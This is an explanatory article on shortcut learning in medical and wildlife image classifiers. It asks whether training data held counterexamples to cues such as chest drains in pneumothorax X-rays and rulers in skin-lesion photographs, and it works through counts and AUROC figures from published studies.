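# Shortcuts in medical and wildlife image classifiers, and whether their training data held counterexamples

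## What counts as a shortcut and as a counterexample to it

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into fixed categories, such as X-rays with and without a fracture, or photographs of different animals. Developers build one by collecting pictures, labeling each with its correct category, and running a training procedure, rather than by writing rules by hand. The program uses millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a score for every category from each picture. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss. After many passes over the pictures, the developers test the model on pictures they held back from training.

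Training does not specify which part of a picture a model should use. A model can lower its loss by detecting a broken bone or the plaster cast around it. If it relies on the cast, it has learned a shortcut, which is a rule that uses a cue associated with the label in the training data but not part of what the label means. Cues in real data include the scenery behind an animal, a hospital's marking on an X-ray, and the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Standard benchmarks don't reveal shortcuts because the test pictures are drawn at random from the same collection as the training pictures, so the cue is associated with the label there too.

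The field has no single formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in use, based on failure in new conditions, the lack of a causal link to the label, and fragility under tiny alterations of the image. The paper's own definition relies on cases where two features disagree. For example, a model might have to separate handwritten digits below five from the rest, with each digit coloured red or green. One error rate is how often the model puts two digits of the same class but different colours into different classes. The other is how often it puts two digits of the same colour but different classes into the same class. When the digit fully determines the label, the paper's measure of shortcut bias equals the average of these two rates, which is 0 for a model that uses only the digit and 1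 for a model that uses only the colour.

Training settles on the cue mostly because it is easier to learn than the proper feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both hinted at the class. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable guide. In the coloured digits, Li and colleagues saw the network learn colour rapidly at the start of training and rely mainly on the digit only later.

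### The four-cell table

Whether the training data contradicted a shortcut is a matter of counting. Take an invented set of 1,000 wrist X-rays, half of them showing a fracture:

| | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|
| **Cast visible** | 400 | 20 |
| **No cast** | 100 | 480 |

The shortcut "a cast means a fracture" gives the right answer on 880 pictures, the aligned examples. It fails on the other 120, the conflicting examples, which are its counterexamples. Much of the literature calls them minority examples. In 20 of them (upper right), the cue appears without the condition, as with a sprain in a cast, and the shortcut wrongly predicts a fracture. In the other 100 (lower left), the condition appears without the cue, and the shortcut misses the fracture. If a cue goes with the healthy label instead, the aligned and conflicting cells swap places.

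Researchers often study shortcuts on Waterbirds, an artificial set of bird pictures on water or land backgrounds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that 95% of waterbirds are placed on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the resulting training counts as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is sex. It has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women, but the people without blond hair are split almost evenly between the sexes.

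A table like this handles one cue at a time. Two cues need eight cells, and the rarest can hold very few images. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested a simple classifier built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, using a benchmark of cars with two planted cues, the background and a nearby object. The classifier got 81% of images right overall but 39% in its worst group, so large-scale pretraining has not eliminated the problem.

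### Filled and empty cells

With both conflicting cells filled, the shortcut costs something in training. In the wrist example it makes 120 errors that a model reading the bone would avoid. How much this matters depends on the proportions, because training minimises an average. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace the reliance on easy cues to this average, in which over-represented groups dominate. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, varied the proportions directly. They built six versions of each dataset and trained an ordinary network on each, recording its accuracy in whichever cell it did worst:

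| Strength of the correlation in training | Waterbirds, worst cell | CelebA, worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4% | 62.2% |
| 80% | 83.4% | 62.2% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 61.1% |
| 95% | 71.3% | 57.2% |
| 99% | 48.7% | 45.6% |
| 100% | 30.3% | 40.0% |

Most of the Waterbirds loss comes after 95%, so even a small share of conflicting pictures helped. The bottom row also compares different situations, because at 100% Waterbirds has no pictures in either conflicting group, while CelebA lacks only blond men.

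A correlation is one-sided when one conflicting cell is empty and the other is filled. If the 20 casts without a fracture are removed from the wrist set, the 100 fractures without a cast still force the model to learn something about bones. But the rule "a cast or a visible break means a fracture" now fits every remaining picture, so nothing penalises the model for calling every cast a fracture. If the 100 fractures without a cast are removed instead, the rule "a cast and a visible break mean a fracture" fits every remaining picture, and the model could miss untreated fractures because they have no cast.

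*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) documents a one-sided case in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Hummingbird feeders appear there only in pictures labelled "hummingbird", and classifiers apply that label to feeders with no bird present, even when bees are sitting on them. Coloured patches that appear only beside harmless moles are another one-sided case.

A model can sometimes give the right answer for a cell that has no training images. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies Waterbirds with the waterbirds on land removed. Ordinary training on the combinations of bird and background assigns the missing one a probability of zero. The paper proves that a model can recover it if bird and background each contribute a separate additive term (an "energy") to the probability of an image. The missing cell is then landbird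 on land, minus landbird on water, plus waterbird on water. The method needs a background label on every training picture, and real collections seldom have such labels for a cue nobody suspected. The paper also proves that no method can extrapolate beyond the combinations such sums can produce. With only the two aligned cells, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, no such sum produces a conflicting cell.

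In the remaining case, both conflicting cells are empty, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) call complete correlation in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. If every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds both score perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Geirhos and colleagues built a small example in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network learned the corners, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, could not have taken that shortcut, so in such cases the model's design determines which rule it learns.

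Lee and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with unlabelled pictures from outside the training set, some of which broke the correlation. They trained one network to produce two rules that disagreed on these pictures, then used a few labels to choose between the rules. Accuracy in the worst cell of Waterbirds was 82%, compared with 35% for a pair of ordinary networks.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) summarizes such a table with one number, a "spurious ratio" that is 1 when the shortcut always agrees with the true label, 0.5 when it is uninformative and 0 when it is always wrong. The wrist set's ratio is 0.88. It would still be 0.88 if all 120 conflicting pictures were in one cell, so the ratio cannot show whether the correlation is one-sided.

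### Scoring a model on its conflicting examples

Medical classifiers usually output a score, and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the standard measure of how well those scores rank patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

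Suppose a model detects only casts, scoring an image 0.9 if it shows one and 0.1 otherwise. Among all pairs of one fractured and one unfractured wrist from the 1,000, the model ranks 76.8% correctly because only the fractured wrist has a cast. Another 22.4% are ties, which count as half. The model therefore reaches a respectable AUROC of 0.768 + 0.112 = 0.88 without using any information about the bones.

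Conflict-set AUROC applies the same calculation to the conflicting examples alone. Here every fractured wrist lacks a cast and scores 0.1, every unfractured wrist has one and scores 0.9, and the result is 0. Real models combine the cue with real evidence, so their results fall between 0 and 1. If two fractured wrists without casts score 0.3 and 0.6, and two unfractured wrists with casts score 0.5 and 0.7, the fractured wrist scores higher in only one of the four pairs, and the conflict-set AUROC is 0.25. A value below 0.5 means the model follows the cue against the label. A value above 0.5 does not rule out reliance on the cue, since a fall from 0.95 overall to 0.70 on the conflict set would still suggest some.

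The measure needs pictures in both conflicting cells. Without both, researchers can compare only parts of the table. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) varied the share of positive X-rays with chest drains, but none of its negative X-rays had drains. This kind of comparison can show whether a classifier misses positive cases without drains, but not whether it raises false alarms on negative cases with them.

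### Three questions that often run together

There are three questions to ask about a shortcut: whether the training data contained counterexamples to it, whether those counterexamples stopped the model from learning it, and whether someone could have used them to find it. Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others.

Experiments suggest that having counterexamples in the training data may not stop a network from using the shortcut. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing size on CelebA, giving the rare groups extra weight. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test pictures in its worst group. The largest made no errors on the training pictures but misclassified more than 60% of the test pictures in that group. They argue that a large network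 can use the cue for the majority and memorise the few exceptions. For large models, discarding most of the majority pictures worked much better than reweighting, which again suggests that the proportion of counterexamples matters.

A model can learn a shortcut despite counterexamples even without excess size. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model with fewer parameters than examples on 1,000 synthetic samples. One input gave the label perfectly. The shortcut was another input, ten times larger in scale, that pointed to the wrong label in about 100 of the samples. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label. It had fitted the counterexamples through their random noise.

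Memorisation can also make the shortcut harder to find. A developer who looks for errors among the training pictures may see none, because the model has fitted the exceptions too. The useful conflicting examples are the ones held back from training. If the developer of the wrist model holds back a random fifth of the pictures, that set will contain about 20 fractures without a cast and four casts without a fracture. If the model reports fractures in all four, a careful reader might notice that these false alarms all involve casts, or might dismiss them as noise.

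A classifier's overall score will not show that it relies on a shortcut. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. It was not using a shortcut, but an overall score hides the failures a shortcut causes in the same way it hid this weak subgroup.

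### What "deployed" can mean

Many well-known shortcut cases involve a research model trained on real clinical or field data. Its makers publish their test results, but no patient's treatment depends on it. A product cleared for sale has passed a regulator's review but may not be in use at any hospital. A shortcut can do harm only in a system in routine use, because only such a system influences actual decisions. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accordingly describe harm to patients as something that could follow if overall results wrongly justified a model's approval or clinical use. Research models can also be easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can count the images in each cell of a public dataset, whereas a company may keep its training images private.

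### Evidence that can fill the table

The best evidence is a hand count, in which people look at the pictures and record whether the cue is there. Its accuracy depends on how well the labellers spot the cue, and someone must first have thought to look for it. Hand counts also often cover only the test set, so the training counts must be inferred from a sample. Records of where each picture came from are easy to obtain and cover whole collections. They can show that all the pictures from a hospital or website had the same label, but not which visible mark the model picked up.

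The model's behaviour provides other, indirect evidence about the table. A drop in accuracy at a new location is consistent with a shortcut, but also with a different camera or different patients. If adding a cue to a picture or removing it changes the score, that is stronger evidence that the model uses the cue, but the training counts remain unknown. In an error audit, a person looks for something the model's mistakes have in common. This can reveal a cue nobody had listed, though Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that it depends on what the auditor notices and can miss rare subgroups. They also tried clustering images automatically, which separated one hidden subgroup well but barely separated others. Outsiders may have only behavioural tests for a commercial product with closed training data, and the table's cells stay blank unless the company discloses the counts.

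## Hand counts of chest drains in collapsed-lung X-rays

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall and keeps the lung from expanding. It can be life-threatening. Doctors may just monitor a small one, but for many patients they insert a flexible plastic tube through the chest wall to let the air out. On an X-ray, this chest drain is a long line with sharp edges, while the pneumothorax may be only a thin dark strip beside the lung.

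A classifier can therefore lower its loss by learning that a drain means a pneumothorax. Ordinary hospital work should supply two kinds of counterexample. Some patients have a pneumothorax but no drain, either before treatment, while doctors are watching a small one, or when the first reader of the X-ray misses it. Others have a drain but no pneumothorax, because the tube is there to remove fluid, because they have had chest surgery, or because the lung has re-expanded but the tube is still in.

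Patients without a drain could benefit most from a pneumothorax detector. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system to find pneumothoraces that radiologists had overlooked. It skipped every X-ray with a drain, since a drain shows that doctors already know something is wrong. It flagged 62 of 20,000 X-ray studies, and a radiologist confirmed that nine were missed pneumothoraces. All the models in this section are research models or prototypes, but a product that relied on drains would be weakest on patients without them.

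### The audit that noticed the drains

The best-known evidence comes from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, which the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017. Software used the radiologists' reports to label each image for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, but did not record whether a drain was present.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took an existing reproduction of CheXNet, a research model often used as a baseline on this collection. A radiologist reviewed its false positives and false negatives and noticed that pneumothoraces without drains were unusually common among the false negatives. The radiologist then checked each pneumothorax in the test set for a drain, and by this count 80% had one.

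The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. At a threshold that correctly classified half of the negative images, it detected 99% of the cases with a drain and 85% of those without one.

The error audit worked as it should, because the held-out images contained enough conflicting examples for a specialist to see a pattern without anyone having to suspect drains beforehand. But the pattern covered only one of the two kinds of conflicting example, collapsed lungs without drains. The paper doesn't report how many of the false alarms had drains, which is where the shortcut's other kind of error would appear.

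Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also asked whether a computer could have found the pattern without the radiologist. They took the network's internal representation of each test-set pneumothorax image (the numbers from which it computes its final scores) and grouped similar images with k-means, a standard clustering method. They tried two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

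The method did not use the drain labels, so it could have run as soon as the network was trained. A person would still have had to look at the two clusters and recognise what separated them. The method also did not group all the cases without drains together, since 16% of the low-error cluster lacked them.

### Pneumothoraces without drains were common in training

The 80% describes test images, but what the network learned depended on its training images. Another hand count, PURRlab's *NEATX* (Non-Expert Annotations of Tubes in X-rays), covers most of these. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes how two data-science students without medical training labelled the images for drains. ChestX-ray14 has 5,302 images with a pneumothorax label. The group set aside 1,592 that the radiologist had already labelled for drains,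 along with any others from the same patients, and the students labelled the remaining 3,709. Both students were certain about 3,543 of them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' description implies that the radiologist's 1,592 images all came from the audited network's test set. If so, the students' 3,709 images include nearly every pneumothorax the network trained on. That would make NEATX close to a full hand count of chest drains in the positive training images, which is rare for any shortcut.

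The students and the radiologist labelled different images, so Cheplygina and colleagues compared their labels indirectly, by training a drain detector on the students' labels. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.92 on images the students had labelled, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two batches labelled by the radiologist, so the students and the radiologist seem to have used similar criteria for what counts as a drain.

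The share of pneumothoraces with a drain is far below 80%. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), which reused the 3,543 labels, reports 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women. Depending on the ratio of men to women, between about 1,790 and 2,030 of these pneumothoraces had no drain. More than half of the positives were therefore counterexamples to the shortcut, but the network still did much worse on cases without a drain.

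One possible explanation is a one-sided correlation. If few patients without a pneumothorax had drains in the training data, the rule "a drain or visible air means a pneumothorax" would have fitted nearly all the training images, however many pneumothorax cases had no drain.

The official division of ChestX-ray14 into test images and the rest probably explains much of the gap between 80% in one hand count and less than 50% in the other. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* that pneumothorax appears in 10.4% of the official test images but only about 3% of the rest. The test patients are therefore not a random sample, and they may include more people with long hospital stays, repeated X-rays and drains.

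The same table lists 1,692 of the 2,665 test-set pneumothoraces as drained, which is 63% and matches neither count. A mixture of the radiologist's and the students' labels would produce such a figure. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, who also used the radiologist's labels, describe them as covering a subset of the official test set. If 80% of those 1,592 images had drains, they would account for about 1,274 drained cases. The other 418 would have to come from the remaining 1,073 images, or 39% of them, which is not far from the students' figure.

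Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' scores also fit a drained share nearer 60%. When drained and undrained cases are compared with the same negatives, the overall AUROC equals the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of cases. With 80% drained, 0.94 and 0.77 average to 0.91, but the paper reports 0.87, which corresponds to a drained share of about 59%. Perhaps the overall score covered every pneumothorax in the test set and the drain labels covered only some of them. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not depend on the drained share, but the 80% figure should not be used as an estimate for the whole collection, and still less for its training images.

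### Nobody knows how many negatives had drains

Neither hand count included any of the more than 100,000 ChestX-ray14 images without a pneumothorax label. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, trained a drain detector on the NEATX labels and ran it on these images. Pedersen and colleagues used the results, in which the detector flagged drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 test-set images without a pneumothorax label, or 46%.

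There is reason to distrust this number because the detector was trained only on pneumothorax images. It never saw a healthy chest, or a drain in a patient whose only problem was fluid, so good results on more pneumothorax images don't show how it behaves on other images. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), another drain detector trained on NEATX found every drain in its held-out NEATX images, with 97.1% accuracy, but the paper warns that the detector's labels for other images may be noisy because nobody verified them.

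Pedersen and colleagues checked five of the X-rays by eye and found drains in three that the detector had marked as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if they were chosen at random, three out of five would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they do show that the detector misses drains, some of them small and near the edge of the picture.

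The detector probably also reports drains that are not there. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, counted drains by hand at a Munich hospital and found them in 12.7% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax. Those patients were all lying down for the X-ray, which usually means they were seriously ill, so drains should be common among them. If the true share in ChestX-ray14 were also 12.7%, the detector would have to wrongly report a drain in 38% of the negatives without one to reach its total.

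The machine labels are also hard to reconcile with the network using drains as a shortcut. If 63% of test-set positives and 46% of negatives had drains, a perfect drain detector would reach an AUROC of only 0.59. The hand-counted share is even lower among the training positives, so a similar share of negatives with drains would leave almost no correlation to learn. Either the network was not using drains much, or far fewer than 46% of the negatives had them.

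The state of the table for ChestX-ray14 is then as follows, with the first column limited to the 3,543 images on which both students were certain:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| **Drain** | about 1,520 to 1,750 | unknown |
| **No drain** | about 1,790 to 2,030 | unknown |

The upper right cell is almost certainly not empty, since Pedersen and colleagues found negatives with chest drains in a sample of five. It is still unclear whether the cell holds hundreds of images or tens of thousands. A hand count of 1,000 randomly chosen negatives would estimate the share with drains to within about three percentage points. This would take little work, since the two students labelled more than three times that many positives.

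### Partial counts in SIIM-ACR and CheXpert

Two other public collections have some drain labels. SIIM-ACR, made for a 2019 competition, has 12,047 chest X-rays, including 2,669 in which an expert has outlined a pneumothorax. Its images come from ChestX-ray14, so although it is better labelled, it is not an independent check. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (2022), Saab, Hooper and colleagues divided it into 10,096 training images and 1,951 for validation and testing, and supplied drain labels for part of the collection.

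They did not publish the four counts, but they did report a conflict-set AUROC (0.455 for an ordinary classifier). Computing that score requires both undrained pneumothoraces and drained negatives, so both conflicting cells contain images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used the same labels to assemble training data in which 75% of the positives had drains and 75% of the negatives had none. This also required conflicting examples, but it does not show how common they were before the selection. Since the SIIM-ACR labels include negatives, publishing the four counts would give the first hand-counted estimate of the missing ChestX-ray14 cell.

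CheXpert is a collection of 224,314 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, again with disease labels that software took from reports. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used it to see whether the drain effect would reappear with different images and different labellers. They trained networks on 4,000 to 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with a pneumothorax, and tested each one against 300 negatives without drains. Only the positives changed:

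| Test positives | CheXpert, 4,000 training images | CheXpert, 24,000 training images | ChestX-ray14, 24,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300 with drains** | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| **150 with, 150 without** | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| **300 without drains** | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Training on six times as much data raised every score but narrowed the gap on CheXpert only from 0.10 to 0.08. The gap was 0.16 on images from ChestX-ray14, which the network had never trained on. The effect is therefore not limited to one collection or one radiologist's labels.

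Every negative in the test lacked a drain, so the test could not show whether drains cause false alarms, although CheXpert does include patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* used drain labels for 972 CheXpert images and found that, among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had drains. About half of the positives in that subset had drains, but this may reflect the labelling procedure, because Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' students kept labelling until they had 300 positives with drains.

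If these shares are accurate, counterexamples to the shortcut would be fairly common in CheXpert's training data, in both directions. But the shares come from a few hundred images, and the rest of CheXpert has no hand labels for drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* had to use a detector. The detector had an AUROC of 0.84, measured on 60 images, and the paper discarded every image for which the detector's output was uncertain.

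### A hospital that counted all four cells

The Munich group supplied what the public collections lack. In an earlier study they had annotated 6,434 supine chest X-rays (taken with the patient lying down) for both pneumothorax and drains. For the 2021 paper they put half of the images in each subgroup aside for training and evaluated models on the other half:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
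|---|---|---|
| **Drain** | 581 | 293 |
| **No drain** | 179 | 2,009 |

The shortcut gives the right answer on 2,590 of these 3,062 images and the wrong one on 472. The errors include many drains without a collapsed lung and many collapsed lungs without a drain, as the clinical reasons for inserting and withholding drains would suggest. The researchers selected images from the hospital's records so that about one in four would show a pneumothorax. The proportion of collapsed lungs is therefore artificial, but the share of images with drains within each group reflects real patients.

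The table also makes it possible to compare drain detection alone with established models, which the public collections do not allow. A program that detected drains perfectly and ignored the lungs would reach an AUROC of 0.81 on the patients with a pneumothorax on one side only. Rueckel and colleagues found that the established models, trained on public data without outlines of the disease, reached at most 0.778 on their images, so the drain detector would have done better on this cohort.

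They followed two prototypes of their own in detail. The earlier one had trained on all of ChestX-ray14, with outlines for 47% of its pneumothoraces. The final one had trained on fewer images (75,067 instead of 112,120), but experts had checked an outline for every positive, and more than half of the images came from other hospitals. For one-sided pneumothorax the scores were:

| Positives, each group against all negatives | Earlier prototype | Final prototype |
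|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| **With a drain** | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| **Without a drain** | 0.601 | 0.831 |

Rueckel and colleagues then compared only the conflicting examples, which were X-rays showing a pneumothorax but no drain and X-rays showing a drain but no pneumothorax. The earlier prototype could no longer tell the two groups apart, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. The final prototype did significantly better when the pneumothorax was larger than 1 cm. These results are direct evidence of the false alarms that the audit of CheXNet and the CheXpert replication could not measure.

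Counterexamples may have contributed to the improvement, but the study cannot isolate their effect because the outlines, cleaner labels and additional hospitals were introduced at the same time. About 3% of the final prototype's training images came from the Munich hospital, and these included all four combinations of drain and disease. Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines, which mark where the disease is and so make a network less likely to rely on a drain elsewhere in the image. They think outlines can also help against unidentified misleading cues, because the person drawing them doesn't need to know what the cue is.

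### Whether drained cases are simply easier

A model could score lower on undrained cases even if it doesn't use drains, because doctors insert drains for larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concede that radiologists often miss small untreated cases, and that this may exaggerate the gap they measured. Saab and colleagues likewise suggest that drained cases may be more extreme.

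In the Munich images, pneumothorax size explains very little of the gap in the earlier prototype's scores, which were 0.767 for cases with a drain and 0.601 for those without. Rueckel and colleagues measured the widest separation between lung and chest wall in each image. Among one-sided cases with a drain, 40% measured under 1 cm, 32% between 1 and 2 cm, and 28% more than 2 cm. Without a drain, the shares were 41%, 27% and 32%. The sizes are probably similar because a drain shrinks a pneumothorax, so by the time of a later X-ray a treated large one may look like an untreated small one.

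Varying only the negatives is a cleaner test because the pneumothorax cases stay the same, so their size cannot explain any difference in performance. Both prototypes were worse at telling pneumothoraces from negatives with drains than from negatives without them, with an exception among pneumothoraces under 1 cm that the researchers attributed to chance. However, some negatives with drains may contain a little leftover air that no radiologist could see on the X-ray, so a few of the apparent false alarms might not be false.

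Graf and colleagues found similar evidence in a test set of 195 pneumothoraces, 156 with drains and 39 without. CheXNet's AUROC was 0.914 on the cases with drains and 0.816 on those without. Graf and colleagues also trained a network of the same general design on X-rays cropped to the lungs, and it scored 0.941 on both groups. If the cases without drains had been inherently harder to see, this network should have scored lower on them too. With only 39 such cases, each network's score on them is uncertain by 0.05 or more, but a large gap is clearly not inevitable.

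That network's training set of 25,173 private images included 6,597 pneumothoraces and 5,742 images with drains, so at least 855 of the pneumothoraces had no drain. Graf and colleagues do not report how many images showed a drain without a pneumothorax. Those images matter most for false alarms, but without a count, the good result cannot be attributed to them. The result could also come from the cropping, which removes much of the tube's path outside the lungs, or from the labels, which people had checked.

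Pneumothorax size could still be part of the explanation in ChestX-ray14, where the patients and the reasons for taking X-rays were different. Comparing drained and undrained cases of equal area would test this, using only the existing SIIM-ACR outlines and Saab and colleagues' drain labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the outlines of 432 pneumothoraces and found that the median one covers 0.8% of the image.

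Faulty disease labels are a further complication. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels of drained cases to be more reliable, and if some undrained "pneumothoraces" in ChestX-ray14 are really healthy lungs, any model will appear to miss them. Cheplygina and colleagues found at best moderate agreement between the collection's software-made labels and three sets of labels from experts who had viewed the images. Drained cases may be mislabelled too. *Searching for Pneumothorax in Half a Million Chest X-Ray Images* (2020) mentions a concern that ChestX-ray14 images with chest tubes often carried a pneumothorax label. If the lung had already re-expanded in some of those images, true counterexamples entered the training data as aligned examples and strengthened the shortcut. To dilute the link between tubes and labels, the study added CheXpert and a third collection, for a total of 34,605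 pneumothoraces, but without drain counts for any of the three, there was no way to tell whether the mixture contained a larger share of counterexamples.

### Newer models that learn from reports

Recent chest X-ray models often learn from images paired with radiologists' written reports instead of a fixed list of labels. Many follow CLIP, training one network on images and another on text so that they produce similar vectors for matching pairs. Such a model can classify an X-ray without further training by comparing it with short descriptions of a disease and of a normal chest. Reports describe far more than a yes-or-no label does, so these models might rely less on chest drains.

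Sourget and colleagues tested six of these models on ChestX-ray14, once with only drained pneumothoraces as positives and once with only undrained ones. Five did better on the drained cases, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of precision and recall adjusted for how rare the disease is. The exception, CXR-CLIP, scored below chance (an AUROC of 0.45) on pneumothorax in another collection, so its result here is not evidence of robustness.

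Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the five, MedCLIP, more closely. They left its image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on the output of successive layers, using ChestX-ray14's pneumothorax labels. The last classifier reached an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than CheXNet's 0.17, but the two numbers probably measure different things. Pedersen and colleagues split both the positives and the negatives by drain status. If they scored each group separately, as this split suggests, they only compared images with drains to each other and images without drains to each other. A model could rely heavily on drains and still show no gap in such a test, because the two images in each comparison have the same drain status.

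The researchers also found signs of the shortcut inside the network. The classifiers' confidence stayed low and similar for all groups through the early layers, and the groups separated only from the thirteenth of sixteen blocks onward. In earlier experiments with artificial cues, confidence had risen similarly late for small, localised marks, such as a red square added to the image. The late separation is consistent with the use of drains, but the disease is also a localised feature and could produce the same pattern. The analysis also used machine-made drain labels for the negatives, and the researchers had found errors in those labels.

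Less is known about drains in the training data of models that learn from reports than in CheXNet's. MedCLIP's image network was trained on CheXpert, a second large hospital collection called MIMIC-CXR, and two smaller sets. Only a small fraction of these images have hand labels for drains, so tests can show that a model does worse on images without a drain, but not how many counterexamples its training data held.

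## Hand counts of rulers, ink and patches in skin-lesion images

A ruler often appears in a photograph of a skin lesion because a doctor is already worried about it, just as a chest drain appears on an X-ray because doctors have already treated the patient. In a popular story, a program seemed to diagnose skin cancer as well as dermatologists did but had learned to detect rulers instead.

The program was a Stanford University research model, published in *Nature* in February 2017. Its makers trained it on about 129,000 images and compared it with 21 dermatologists. The usual source for the ruler story is a three-page letter from members of the same group, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), which replied to two other letters about the promise and pitfalls of such programs. They warned that models trained on unstandardised photographs will use features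 such as lighting and pen marks. They gave their own algorithm as an example, writing that it "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and explained that images with rulers were more often malignant in their data.

The passage gives no count of rulers and describes no experiment, such as erasing the ruler and running the model again. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist in the group, had told the story to The Daily Beast before the letter appeared. In Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, he said that images with rulers were more likely to be malignant "on average". This implies that some benign lesions had rulers too, so the training data probably contained counterexamples, but the group gave no numbers.

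Later versions are more dramatic. In *AI and the ruler*, a post on the website Weird Universe, Alex (2023) traced one of them to the letter. In that version, saliency methods (which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output) revealed that the ruler influenced the model more than anything else. The passage in the letter describes only a tendency that the group had noticed, without mentioning saliency methods or comparing rulers with other features.

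### Why doctors measure worrying lesions

Diameter is one of the five signs in the ABCDE checklist for recognising melanoma, along with asymmetry, border, colour and evolution over time. Novoa told The Daily Beast that dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that concern them. In a survey reported by Dermatology Times, 92% of dermatologists carried rulers, compared with 44% of medical students and 22% of the internal medicine group. All three groups estimated a lesion's size most accurately when the photograph included a ruler.

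A ruler is therefore informative, but it reflects the doctor's suspicion, which a diagnostic program should not need. Ordinary practice should also supply both kinds of counterexample, since many lesions that worry a doctor turn out to be harmless and doctors photograph some cancers without a ruler.

### A rough count of rulers

Outsiders can check this in the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public collection that many research models train on. Most of its images are dermoscopic, which means that the photographer used a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used 21,654 ISIC images and made what they call a "very rough cursory count" of rulers and similar measures. They found them in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, which gives approximately this table:

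| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruler** | 300 | 970 |
| **No ruler** | 1,980 | 18,400 |

The dataset contains many benign lesions with rulers and many malignant lesions without them. About three quarters of the lesions with rulers are benign, and a program that detected rulers perfectly but ignored the lesions would reach an AUROC of only 0.54.

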